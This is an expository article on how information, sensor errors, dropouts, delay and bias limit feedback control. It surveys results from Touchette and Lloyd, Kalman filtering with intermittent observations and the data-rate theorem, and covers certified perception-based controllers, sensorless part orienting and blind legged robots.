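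Repeated measurements waste information in a different way. For example, the second reading of a slowly changing temperature mostly repeats the first. In *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, Cao and Feito (2012) review results on controllers that act many times. The total entropy such a controller removes by using information is the sum of the contributions from each step, and each contribution includes only information not already contained in all the earlier commands.

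They also describe one of the few cases where physicists have worked out how much information improves control in units other than entropy. In a feedback ratchet, a controller switches a force field on and off so that particles jostled by a fluid drift in one direction. In the version they discuss, the controller measures only which way the net force would push, so it gets at most one bit per step. The extra drift speed over the best open-loop controller, which takes no measurements, is at most proportional to the square root of the information, while the extra power is at most proportional to the information itself. With a quarter of the information, the limit on extra speed falls by half and the limit on extra power by three quarters.

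### When the camera makes mistakes

Suppose the camera over the fair coin shows the wrong face with probability e, and the controller keeps its rule of turning the coin over when it sees tails. Every correct reading leads to heads and every wrong one to tails. The coin therefore ends up tails with probability e, and the controller removes

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of entropy. For a fair coin this equals the information from the camera.

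| Error rate, e | Information, and entropy removed | Heads under the original rule | Heads under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0% | 100% |

With an error rate of 10%, the camera loses nearly half the information. At 50% it provides no information, so the controller is open-loop and turns the coin at random.

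As the error rate rises further, the camera's readings become informative again. At 100%, the controller again removes all the entropy, but the coin ends up tails every time. To get heads, the controller would have to correct for the camera's inverted readings.

The controller has to get that knowledge from the designer or by checking how the coin actually ended up. The camera's readings alone aren't enough, because a fair coin produces equal numbers of heads and tails readings on either kind of camera.

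A controller also needs information about what its commands do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows how much of this information the best policy contains. The agent in the paper always observes its state correctly, but nothing is known at first about how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If there are n states and m possible actions, learning which policy is best provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. With two states and two actions, as for the coin, that is two bits, one for the right command in each state. This information is about how the world works, and it can all be built into a controller whose sensors provide no information about the present.

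The inverted camera also shows that an outcome can have low entropy and still be the wrong one. Entropy depends only on how spread out the probabilities are, so "always tails" has the same entropy as "always heads". Similarly, in the room whose thermometer was stuck at 15 degrees, the heater never switched off. Two such rooms that start ten degrees apart would be only about one degree apart after 22 steps. Their controllers would have removed a great deal of uncertainty without any information, but both rooms would be far too hot. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, though they consider the ability to limit it a prerequisite.

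One way to avoid relying on entropy is to compare whole distributions of outcomes. *Do-Divergence*, an online essay, imagines a second controller that gives the same commands in the same proportions as the first, but without regard to its readings. The difference between their results is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

where p gives the probabilities of the outcomes with the real controller and q those with the blind one. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it can never exceed the mutual information between the real controller's readings and its commands. If the readings tell the controller nothing about the world, the outcomes are therefore exactly as likely as they would be with a blind copy.

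The essay applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a box by opening and closing a door. The demon needs about n bits of information to get n molecules into the intended half. But this measure doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones either, because a demon that sorted every molecule into the wrong half would score just as high.

### From entropy to reward

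Robot designers usually want to know how well a robot can do a job, rather than how much entropy it can remove. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) assigns each step of the job a reward between 0 and 1, and calculates an upper limit on the average reward that any controller could earn with a given sensor. The limit holds no matter how large the controller's neural network is or how its designers trained it.

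For a job with a single step, the limit depends on two numbers. One is R, the highest expected reward that a robot could earn open-loop. The other is I, the information that a reading supplies about the state. The "task-relevant information potential" of the sensor is the largest p between 0 and 1 for which

p log₂(p/R) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − R)] ≤ I

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability R. When I is zero, p can only equal R, so a sensor that provides no information adds nothing. A larger I lets p rise further above R. The Kullback–Leibler version is the most familiar, but Majumdar and colleagues allow other measures of divergence, some of which give tighter limits.

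The proof compares two runs of the same policy, one with real sensor readings and one with readings drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the state. The runs differ only in their readings, and turning readings into actions and rewards can't make the runs easier to tell apart than the readings themselves. With a suitable choice of that distribution, the divergence between the two expected rewards is therefore at most I. A policy whose readings are unrelated to the state is open-loop, so its expected reward can't exceed R. Together, these two limits make p an upper bound on the policy's expected reward with real readings.

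The argument extends Fano's inequality, a result from communication theory that limits how reliably anyone can guess a message sent through a noisy channel. For the fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads, R is 0.5. The camera with a 10% error rate supplies 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a limit of 0.9, which the controller achieved.

For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step, they add the best open-loop reward for that step to the limit they calculated for the later steps, then apply the formula to the total.

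The first example is a row of five cells: two empty cells, the goal, another empty cell and a pool of lava. The robot starts in any cell except the lava, with equal probability. It moves left or right but can't leave the goal or the lava. On each of five steps, it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere.

The fixed sequence "left, right, right" brings the robot to the goal from every starting cell. It arrives on the first move from the cell beside the lava and on the third move from either of the other two empty cells. This earns 3.425 on average without any sensing. When the sensor reports a cell at random, the calculated limit is 3.5, so no policy could do much better. A robot that always knew its position would average 4.1, so a perfect sensor would add less than 0.7.

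Catching a ball depends much more on sensing. The robot moves sideways to stay under a falling ball, which is as likely to drift left as right, so no fixed sequence of movements works well. Majumdar and colleagues calculated a limit on how well any software could do with a sensor whose typical errors are half a metre in the ball's horizontal position and 0.75 metres per second in its horizontal speed. A standard controller with a noiseless sensor scored above that limit, so better software could not make up for errors that large.

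In the last example, a robot must choose one of ten preset paths past six randomly placed cylinders, and its expected reward is its probability of avoiding a collision. Its sensor takes noisy distance measurements along several rays, each with a 5% chance of missing an obstacle. With five rays, the limit on expected reward is 0.79, which is calculated from random samples and holds with 95% confidence. A neural network with 50 rays reached about 0.86. A designer who needs more than 0.79 should therefore replace the five-ray sensor instead of training a bigger network.

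If the cylinders always left the same gap, however, R would be high from the start, and a very poor sensor would be good enough. This agrees with Goodwin's point that whether a sensor is adequate depends on the task, and it quantifies the difference between tasks.

### Which sensor is better, and when a reading does harm

Majumdar and colleagues could rank their two depth sensors because they had fixed the task. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every task exactly when someone who has the first source could imitate the second by scrambling the first source's readings, without making any new observations. For example, a controller can use a camera with a 10% error rate to imitate one with a 20% error rate by reversing one reading in eight at random.

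If scrambling the first sensor's readings can turn it into the second, the first is at least as useful for every task, because anyone who has it could scramble its readings and act as though they had the second. Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if no amount of scrambling turns the first sensor into the second, there is some task for which the second sensor allows better performance.

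Blackwell's ordering ranks an inverted camera equal to an accurate one, because swapping the labels turns either camera's readings into the other's. A camera that shows random faces ranks last, since any controller could simulate its readings with dice. But many pairs of sensors cannot be ranked. For example, one sensor may show whether a parcel is in the left or right half of a shelf, and another whether it is at the front or the back. If all four positions are equally likely, each sensor supplies one bit, but neither sensor's readings can be simulated from the other's, and a robot arm may need only one of them. Majumdar and colleagues point out that most pairs of sensors are also incomparable in a similar ordering that roboticists use.

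Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed in 1966 how to calculate the value of information for a particular decision. This is the expected reward from giving the best command for each reading, minus the expected reward from the best single command. If heads pays £1, the camera with a 10% error rate is worth 40p for a fair coin, since it raises the chance of heads from 50% to 90%.

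The same camera doesn't improve control if the coin starts out heads 95% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, there will be about 50 tails, and the camera will show 45 of them correctly. But it will also show tails for 95 of the 950 heads. When the camera shows tails, the coin is still heads about two times in three, so the best command is to leave it alone. That is also the best command when the camera shows heads, so the reading never changes the decision. The camera still supplies about 0.12 bits of information, and for these figures the formula of Majumdar and colleagues allows a perfect score, although no controller can do better than 95%. The formula gives an upper limit on what a sensor can add, and the actual gain can be smaller.

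Free information from a sensor can't lower an ideal decision maker's expected reward, because the decision maker can always ignore the reading and give the command it would have given without it. This argument assumes that the decision maker knows how the readings relate to the state of the world.

A controller with a wrong model of its sensor has no such protection. Suppose it treats the camera as perfect and turns the coin over whenever the camera shows tails. The coin that started out heads 95% of the time ends up heads 90% of the time, and its entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.47 bits, so the controller would have done better without the camera. MCAS made the same kind of mistake on Lion Air flight 610, where it treated a vane with a constant error as accurate.

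Touchette and Lloyd's example of a proportional controller shows how a better model of the sensor can turn a harmful reading into a useful one. For instance, a cart that should stand on a mark might start off it by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, while the sensor that measures this distance has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If the controller moves the cart back by the full reading, it cancels the original distance but adds the sensor's error. The cart's distance from the mark then has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, twice what it would be if the controller had not moved the cart.

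The best fraction of the reading to use is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the starting position and N is the variance of the sensor's errors. Here that fraction is one fifth. Using it reduces the standard deviation to about 0.89 centimetres, and the controller uses all of the 0.16 bits that the sensor supplies. Choosing that fraction requires knowing how noisy the sensor is. Majumdar and colleagues also assume that the designer's description of the sensor is accurate, and leave inaccurate descriptions to future work. They suggest searching a range of plausible descriptions for the one that gives the lowest limit.

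## How unreliable can sensing be before control is lost?

A cart on level ground stays put if nobody moves it, and an unheated room settles at the outside temperature. A controller with a bad sensor can ignore it in both cases, and the error stays limited. A broom balanced on an open palm is less forgiving, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. The simplest model of a system that drifts away like this is

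x(next) = a·x + u + w

Here x is the distance from the target, u is the controller's command, and w is a random disturbance that averages zero. Without control or disturbances, x is multiplied by a at each step. In the heated room a was 0.9, so each step removed a tenth of any deviation. If a is 1.5, a deviation of one centimetre grows to 58 centimetres in ten steps. Open-loop control can't prevent this, because its commands don't depend on x and so can't cancel it. Whenever a is above 1 or below −1, the controller needs readings, and the question is how many it can miss.

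### When readings go missing

Suppose the sensor is exact, but each reading reaches the controller with probability p, and the controller knows when one is missing. When a reading arrives, the controller commands u = −a·x, which cancels everything except the new disturbance. When none arrives, the controller's best guess is that x is still zero, so it does nothing and the deviation grows by a factor of a. If M is the mean square of x and W is the variance of the disturbance, then

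M(next) = a²(1 − p)·M + W

If a²(1 − p) is below 1, M settles at W / (1 − a²(1 − p)). Otherwise it grows without limit. The controller therefore needs p above 1 − 1/a², which is 0.56 for a = 1.5 and 0.75 for a = 2.

Performance worsens sharply near the threshold. With a = 1.5 and W = 1, the mean square is 1.3 if 90% of readings arrive, 10 if 60% arrive, and 100 if 56% arrive, but it grows without bound if only 55% arrive.

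*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) proved that such a threshold exists for a much larger class of systems, with several variables and noisy sensors. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state, predicts the next state from a model and then corrects the prediction with a reading, giving the reading more weight when the prediction is less certain. If a reading is missing, the filter keeps its prediction. The filter's mean square error stays bounded if the probability that a reading arrives is above a critical value, and can grow without limit otherwise. The critical value is at least 1 − 1/α², where α is the size of the system's largest growth factor, and equals that bound for systems with one variable or only one unstable direction.

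The paper's example has a growth factor of −1.25, which gives a threshold of 36% of readings arriving. In a simulation, moving from just below the threshold to just above it cut the estimation error by a factor of about a thousand. The threshold also depends on the filter changing its weights. By the paper's formula, a filter that always used the weight that is best when no readings are missing would need about 45% of readings to arrive, because it would correct too little after a gap.

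This result is about estimating the state, though *Time Varying Optimal Control with Packet Losses* (Sinopoli and colleagues) extended the work to control. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) computed the threshold for most systems with several variables. It can be well above 1 − 1/α² if regularly spaced readings keep measuring the same combination of variables. For example, if one variable doubles each step, another doubles and changes sign, and the sensor measures only their sum, then every second reading measures the same combination, and about 94% of readings must arrive instead of 75%. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai) showed that taking the readings at slightly random times lowers the threshold back to 1 − 1/α².

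These results assume a linear system, an accurate model of it, normally distributed noise, and independent losses. The last assumption is often the least realistic. A sensor that works 90% of the time is well above the threshold for a = 1.5, but if its failures come in blocks of twenty steps, each block lets a deviation grow more than 3,000-fold. Sinopoli and colleagues leave correlated losses to future work, but expect them when, for instance, a tracked vehicle nears the edge of a sensor network.

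Whether control is lost also depends on how one measures the deviation. With a = 1.5 and half the readings missing, the mean square of x grows without bound, yet half the time a reading has just arrived and x is no larger than a single disturbance. The mean square grows because of rare, long gaps between readings. Ten readings in a row go missing only about once in a thousand times, but such a gap multiplies the squared deviation by more than 3,000, and longer gaps contribute even more to the mean. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, a 2009 paper, points out that the average size of the error has a different threshold from the average of its square. In the one-variable model, the average size stays bounded if p is above 1 − 1/a, which is one third for a = 1.5. Neither threshold rules out a single large deviation, which is enough to make a balanced broom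 fall.

### How many bits the controller needs

A reading can also arrive on time and contain too little detail. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. One step later, the system has stretched the interval to |a|·L, and the disturbance has added a bit more. If the sensor can send R bits, it can specify which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains x, so the controller's uncertainty falls to |a|·L / 2^R. The interval stays bounded only if the cutting outpaces the stretching, which requires

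R > log₂|a|

This is the data-rate theorem. For a = 1.5, the minimum data rate is 0.585 bits per step. Three bits every five steps are just enough, because the interval grows by a factor of 7.6 in five steps and three bits divide it into eight parts. One bit every two steps is too few, since the bit only halves an interval that has grown by a factor of 2.25. The entropy bound of Touchette and Lloyd leads to the same minimum, because the system adds log₂|a| bits of uncertainty at each step and no open-loop command can remove them.

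If a system has several unstable modes (independent patterns of motion that each grow by their own factor), the bits needed for each mode add up, so a machine with modes that grow by factors of 2 and 1.5 needs more than 1.585 bits per step. Modes that shrink by themselves need none. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (2009), Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues credit Tatikonda and Mitter with an influential analysis for disturbances of limited size, and Nair and Evans with extending it to disturbances that can be arbitrarily large. If the sensor must send one of a fixed set of messages at every step, *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) states that the set must contain more than |a| messages. Two are enough when a = 1.5, but three are needed when a = 2.

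The minimum for a system with a = 1.5 is less than one bit per step, while a camera produces millions of bits per image. That minimum could keep the system from running away if it carried the right information, but it would not hold the system very steady. With one bit per step, the interval settles at four times the width of the disturbance, and with two bits, at 1.6 times.

Minero and colleagues also connected the data-rate theorem to the threshold for missing readings. They let the number of bits vary at random and required that, on average, the bits shrink the squared error by more than the system stretches it. For readings of R bits that arrive with probability p, this means

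a² × [(1 − p) + p / 2^(2R)] < 1

If p is 1, this is the data-rate theorem. If R is unlimited, it is the condition for exact readings that sometimes go missing. Between those extremes, coarser readings have to arrive more often:

| Bits in each reading | Share that must arrive, a = 1.5 | Share that must arrive, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1% | Impossible |
| 2 | 59.3% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 76.2% |
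| Unlimited | 55.6% | 75.0% |

Once each reading carries two or three bits, extra detail barely reduces the number of readings the controller needs. A designer whose sensor keeps dropping out should therefore fix the dropouts before buying a more precise sensor.

These figures assume that every bit that arrives is correct. A link that sometimes flips bits is harder to use. Engineers normally protect messages from such errors by spreading them over long blocks, but an unstable system drifts further off course while the controller waits for the block to finish. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the link's ordinary capacity is therefore the wrong measure. The chance that the controller still has an older bit wrong must fall quickly enough to keep up with the system's growth. On many noisy links, large deviations remain fairly likely even with the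 best controller, because their probability falls only as a power of their size.

### Bias, delay and reversed signs

A biased sensor loses no information, so it can pass every test above. If it always reads b too high, x stays bounded but settles at the wrong value. Suppose a = 1.5 and the controller commands −1.5 times the reading. Then x settles where x = 1.5x − 1.5(x + b), which gives x = −1.5b. The system's distance from the target is therefore 1.5 times the sensor's error.

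Engineers often remove a lasting offset with integral action, in which the controller adds up the measured errors and keeps adjusting the command as long as the total is changing. If a window is open in a heated house, for example, integral action raises the heating until the thermometer shows the right temperature. The total stops changing only when the measured error is zero. If the sensor has a bias b, this happens when the true error x satisfies x + b = 0, so the true error is as large as the bias. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high and the setting is 20, the controller will hold the house at 17.

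Averaging readings reduces noise, because random errors partly cancel, but it does not reduce bias. The average of 100 readings with independent errors of 2 centimetres is off by about 0.2 centimetres, but if every reading is 2 centimetres too high, so is the average. Bias may also be impossible to detect from the readings alone. In the model above, a bias of b produces the same readings as an accurate sensor on a system with a constant push of (a − 1)·b in the opposite direction.

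Delay does more harm the faster the system drifts. If readings are exact but one step old, a controller that multiplies them by a constant can stabilise a system with a = 1.5 only if the constant is between 0.5 and 1. Without the delay, any constant between 0.5 and 2.5 would work. If a is 2 or more, no constant works with the delay. A controller with a good model can do better by using its own past commands to predict the present state, but it can't predict disturbances it hasn't observed. Even then, for a = 2, one step of delay raises the mean square deviation fivefold, and three steps raise it 85-fold.

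If a = 1.5 and the sensor's sign is reversed, like the inverted thermometer's, the controller that normally cancels the whole deviation instead triples it at each step. Doing nothing would multiply it by only 1.5. When only some readings are faulty, the same controller can tolerate up to 44% missing, but only 11% reversed if it can't detect which ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give a similar example with rewards in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their three-state toy environment, an adversary always shows the agent a false state. The policy that would be best with correct observations gets no reward, but a random policy still gets some because it doesn't use the observations.

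### Controllers that rely on learned perception

Many robots now estimate their position from camera images with a neural network. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, warn that such a network can have "wildly biased, state-dependent errors", unlike the independent noise in control textbooks. For example, it may work well on a dry road but consistently misplace the lane in fog. Researchers can't look up p or b for such a network, so they have mostly tried to bound its errors and design a controller that is safe for any error within the bound.

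Zhang and colleagues studied unreliable sensing in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. In their model, the agent observes not the true state but any state an adversary picks from a permitted set around it. They proved that the lost reward is at most a constant times the largest change the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities. This suggested a training method that penalises policies for reacting strongly to small changes in what they observe, which made agents considerably more robust in their experiments. The bound is loose. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest single reward, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, against such an adversary, there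 may be no policy that is best from every state. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trained the agent and its adversary in turns.

Sun and colleagues tried to guarantee that a vehicle would stay in a safe region. They used examples of true and perceived states to build an estimator that turns each perceived state into a set of states that should contain the true one with 95% probability. They then trained a controller to be safe for every state in the set. If the set always contains the true state and the trained controller meets their mathematical condition everywhere, the vehicle provably never leaves the region. But, as they acknowledge, the 95% applies to each state separately, not to a whole journey. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of producing a set that omits the true state, the chance of this never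 happening in 100 readings would be 0.6%.

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps this conditional form. In Jackson's terms, the limit on perception errors is part of E, the assumptions about the environment, and the proofs show that the vehicle is safe if E is true. Two papers widen the range of errors that a proof can cover. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks a controller against the worst possible sequence of estimation errors up to a fixed time. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) considers geometric changes to the image, which are more like what a moving camera encounters than small changes to individual pixels are.

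It is harder to know that the limit holds. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) describes an earlier method by Dean and colleagues that guarantees safety by adding a margin proportional to a known maximum error, but notes that the true error can far exceed this maximum when the network receives an image unlike its training data. Yun and Azizan's own method widens the margin whenever the network seems uncertain, for example when several separately trained copies give different answers. It kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe in simulations, but they offer this as empirical assurance, not proof. If all the copies gave the same wrong answer, the margin would stay narrow.

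*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of possible states. The set contains the true state with a probability the designer chooses, as long as new data resemble the data used for calibration. The agent may take an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. But the agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the new data may not resemble the calibration data. Even the guarantee the paper aims to establish covers only one action at a time and assumes perfect perception afterwards. The paper does prove a limit on the risk over many steps, but only for agents that always perceive correctly. If each action may carry a 1% risk, that limit reaches 63% after 100 steps.

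*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan et al., 2026) guarantees that a robot controlled from camera images will satisfy its constraints for a fixed number of steps if the limit it places on perception error is valid. The limit can vary from place to place, so the planner can choose a route where perception error is small. In a simulated car park with a large obstruction in the camera's view, the method steered the car around the hidden area, while a controller that treated its estimates as exact drove through that area.

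The limit, when fitted to 50 calibration samples, covered the error in 91.4% of randomly chosen test states. With 500 samples, it covered the error in 99%. The car still violated a constraint in 1.6% of its 750 runs, compared with 6.5% for the controller that made no allowance for estimation error. The proof rules out violations if its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs. A simulated quadcopter had no violations with either controller.

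*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests a correction for cars that use cameras to stay in lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. A second network infers which states could have produced each output of the perception system, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true one. Miao and colleagues call the assurance this provides "semi-formal". The correction prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios where the original system had been unsafe, and added only 2.8% to the average journey time in the corrected scenarios. They attribute the 12 failures to cases where the second network's set of possible states did not fully match the perception system's real errors.

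## Which goals can be reached without sensing, or by acting at random?

Factories have long used machines without sensors to orient parts precisely. Goldberg's *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* describes one such machine, the vibratory bowl feeder, which shakes small parts up a spiral track. Pins and cutouts make any part that lies the wrong way fall back into the bowl and travel up the track again, so the parts that reach the top all face the same way.

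Specialists design each track by trial and error, which can take months. Goldberg wanted a feeder that a computer could program from a drawing of the part.

### Two squeezes that straighten a part

Goldberg's machine is a gripper with two parallel jaws. Its only action is to turn to some angle, close the jaws as far as they will go, and open them again.

Suppose a flat part, 3 centimetres by 2, lies between the jaws at an unknown angle. As the jaws close, they turn the part in whichever direction lets them come closer together, until two of its edges lie flat against them. If the long side is at an angle θ to the jaws, between 0 and 90 degrees, the distance between the jaws is

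3 sin θ + 2 cos θ

The part's width, measured between the jaws, is greatest when its long side is about 56 degrees from them. A squeeze turns the part until its long side is parallel to the jaws if it starts at a smaller angle, or perpendicular to them if it starts at a larger one. One squeeze therefore leaves only two possible orientations, 90 degrees apart. If the gripper then turns by 45 degrees, the long side is 45 degrees from the jaws in both cases. That is less than 56, so a second squeeze makes it parallel to the jaws.

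| Long side at the start | After a squeeze at 0° | After a squeeze at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0° | 45° |
| 50° | 0° | 45° |
| 70° | 90° | 45° |
| 120° | 90° | 45° |
| 160° | 0° | 45° |

With this plan, the part can be misaligned by up to 11 degrees before the second squeeze and still end up straight.

Goldberg proved that such a plan exists for every polygon. His algorithm works backwards from the widest range of angles that one squeeze turns into a single angle, which is 112 degrees wide for this rectangle. It then looks for a wider range that one squeeze narrows enough to fit inside the first. For the rectangle, the full 180 degrees works, because a squeeze narrows it to 90. Other shapes need more rounds, but the algorithm can always find the next range. A squeeze leaves the gap between two angles unchanged on average over all starting angles, so if it widens the gap from some starting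 angles, it must narrow it from others. The only exception is a gap that no squeeze changes, which is a symmetry of the part or the gripper.

The plan for the rectangle leaves one such symmetry, so the rectangle can end up with its ends swapped. This makes no difference for a rectangle, but it would for a part shaped like the front of a house. For that part, Goldberg has the gripper push before it squeezes, and three of these push-and-squeeze actions, at 0, 72 and 135 degrees, leave only one possible orientation.

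In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the gripper removes all the uncertainty about the part's angle with no information from a sensor. Squeezing brings many starting angles to the same final angle, so the open-loop term in their inequality is large. Their coin was harder to control because turning it over swaps heads and tails instead of bringing both to the same state.

The proof assumes a flat part of known shape, alone between the jaws, with no friction against them. The plans worked in almost all trials on real robots, but occasionally a part did not finish turning. Goldberg suspected that the push had been too short or that the estimate of the part's centre of mass was wrong. A gripper without sensors can't detect such a failure, so a factory would need to check the parts later.

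### Tilting trays and pushing blind

Goldberg's work followed *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988), in which a robot tilted a tray with an object sliding in it. For some objects, a suitable series of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. Erdmann and Mason's planner calculated the tilts from a simple model of sliding, and they report that the resulting programs "sometimes" worked. They describe the method as "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries", since the walls of the tray do what a program would otherwise do with a sensor and an if-statement.

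*Gaining Information Without Sensors* (LaValle, 2020) illustrates a tray with barriers glued into it, where six tilts bring a ball to the same corner from any starting position. After each tilt, the planner works out every place where the ball could have stopped, and the plan is finished when only one is left. The planner therefore needs an accurate map of the tray. *Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey of robots that act to perceive, also stresses that sensorless manipulation needs a model of how actions reduce uncertainty.

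In *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018) tried doing without the planner too. In simulation, they ran 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, each from 10,000 starting positions of an Allen key. With 29 of the sequences, the key ended up in the same place and at the same angle every time, as far as a coarse grid of 64 cells could show. The fastest sequence needed eight tilts, while Erdmann and Mason's plan needed five.

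Random tilts work because once two starting positions lead to the same place, they stay together, as long as the same tilt always has the same effect. Uneven friction undermines this. The fastest sequence failed to bring the key to a single place on any of seven simulated trays with medium or high variation in friction. On a real robot, 500 runs of one sequence reduced the uncertainty but did not eliminate it.

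Only the choice of sequence is random in this experiment. Every run of a given sequence uses the same tilts, so each sequence is a fixed plan.

Sensorless methods can also move an object along a path. In *Caging in Time* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm pushed objects around a table with a straight bar. The planner keeps track of every position the object could be in and chooses each push to keep all those positions inside a moving boundary. The bar acts like a cage with only one side present at a time. A heart-shaped object followed a figure of eight for ten laps with an average error of about 10 millimetres, whereas a bar that simply followed the path soon lost the object. The arm also balanced and caught a tennis ball without sensing.

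Wang and colleagues compared their plan with a controller that tracked the object. The two were about equally accurate when tracking was perfect, but the plan did better when the researchers added noise or delays. The comparison favours the plan somewhat, since the controller was set to correct half of the measured error (up to a maximum push) however noisy the measurement was. A controller that gave noisy readings less weight would probably have done better. Making the plan also requires knowing the object's size and roughly where it starts. People swapped objects partway through one run, and the robot still succeeded as long as the new object was somewhere the old one could have been.

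Kristek and Shell, who use cheap sensorless robots to deform objects, cite Mason's complaint that roboticists had come to see sensors as the only way to reduce uncertainty. These experiments support him, but they all require someone to know a lot about the task beforehand.

### Motion that corrects itself

A machine can bounce a ball on a paddle without sensing the ball if the paddle is rising but slowing down when it hits the ball. A ball that comes down late hits a slower paddle, so it bounces lower and comes down sooner next time.

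Suppose the ball keeps half its speed relative to the paddle at each bounce, and the paddle is slowing at half the acceleration of gravity. Let x be how late the ball is, and y how much longer than usual its last flight took. Ignoring small differences in the paddle's height, the equations are

y(next) = 0.5y − 1.5x

x(next) = x + y(next)

If the ball reaches the paddle 20 milliseconds late, it is 10 milliseconds early on each of the next two bounces, then 5 milliseconds late on the two after that. The error halves every two bounces, even though the paddle follows a fixed schedule, because the paddle is slowing down when it hits the ball. If it were speeding up at the same rate, the error would soon nearly triple at every bounce.

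The open-loop commands in the previous section could push the broom but not stop its lean from growing. The paddle's schedule, in contrast, determines whether a deviation grows or shrinks. A gust of wind could still blow the ball past the edge of the paddle.

Some two-legged machines can also walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or controller, as the engineer Tad McGeer described in 1990. Roughly, each step down the slope adds a fixed amount of energy, and each footfall removes a fixed share of the machine's energy, so deviations from a steady walk shrink. If that share is 30%, a machine with 10 units more energy than a steady walk needs will have 7 too many after one step and 4.9 after two. The slope has to be suitable, and the machine can't stop or avoid a hole.

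No fixed plan works for felling a tree of unknown thickness. Suppose a robot has to chop until the tree falls and then put the axe away, and swinging again after the tree has fallen would ruin the axe. A plan with 20 chops fails on a tree that needs 21 and ruins the axe on a tree that needs 19. Choosing the number of chops at random works only some of the time. A one-bit sensor that reports after each chop whether the tree is still standing solves the problem for every thickness.

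If extra chops did no harm and no tree needed more than 100, the robot could make 100 chops every time and wouldn't need the sensor. Many real tasks don't allow this kind of excess. *Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution* (2021) notes that completely robust open-loop plans are hard to find and may not exist for many problems that involve moving objects.

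### Blind robots that still sense

A robot without a camera may still have other sensors, even though people often call it blind. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that uses only its joint angles and body motion. The controller controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure in an underground competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It also never failed in the paper's forest tests, where the robot often fell in mud and thick vegetation when using an older controller.

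The controller relies on a record of recent movements. If a foot catches on a step, the leg does not move as it normally would, and the controller lifts the foot higher. Nobody programmed this reflex. Lee and colleagues first trained a "teacher" in simulation that knew the exact shape of the ground, then trained the final controller to copy the teacher using body sensing alone. With a load of 10 kilograms, which it had never carried in training, the robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres. (The tests had only ten trials for each height.)

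The robot therefore adjusts its movements using feedback from the ground. Lee and colleagues point out that snow, water and dense plants can all mislead cameras, while the joint sensors keep working. But touch reveals an obstacle only on contact. The robot can respond to a step after touching it, but it would detect a cliff too late to avoid falling. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes a successor that combines both kinds of sensing.

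In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated robot even less information. It sensed only its own movement and had to reach a point some metres away in a house it had never been in. It succeeded 95.1% of the time. A robot with a depth camera, which another team had trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded 94.0% of the time. The camera helped mainly with path efficiency, on which the sighted robot scored 83.0% and the blind one 62.9%.

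The blind robot spends most of its time following walls. It has no touch sensor, but if it tries to move forward and hardly moves, it has probably hit something. Wijmans and colleagues could tell with 98% accuracy from its memory whether it had just collided. They could also reconstruct a rough map of the free space it had passed through.

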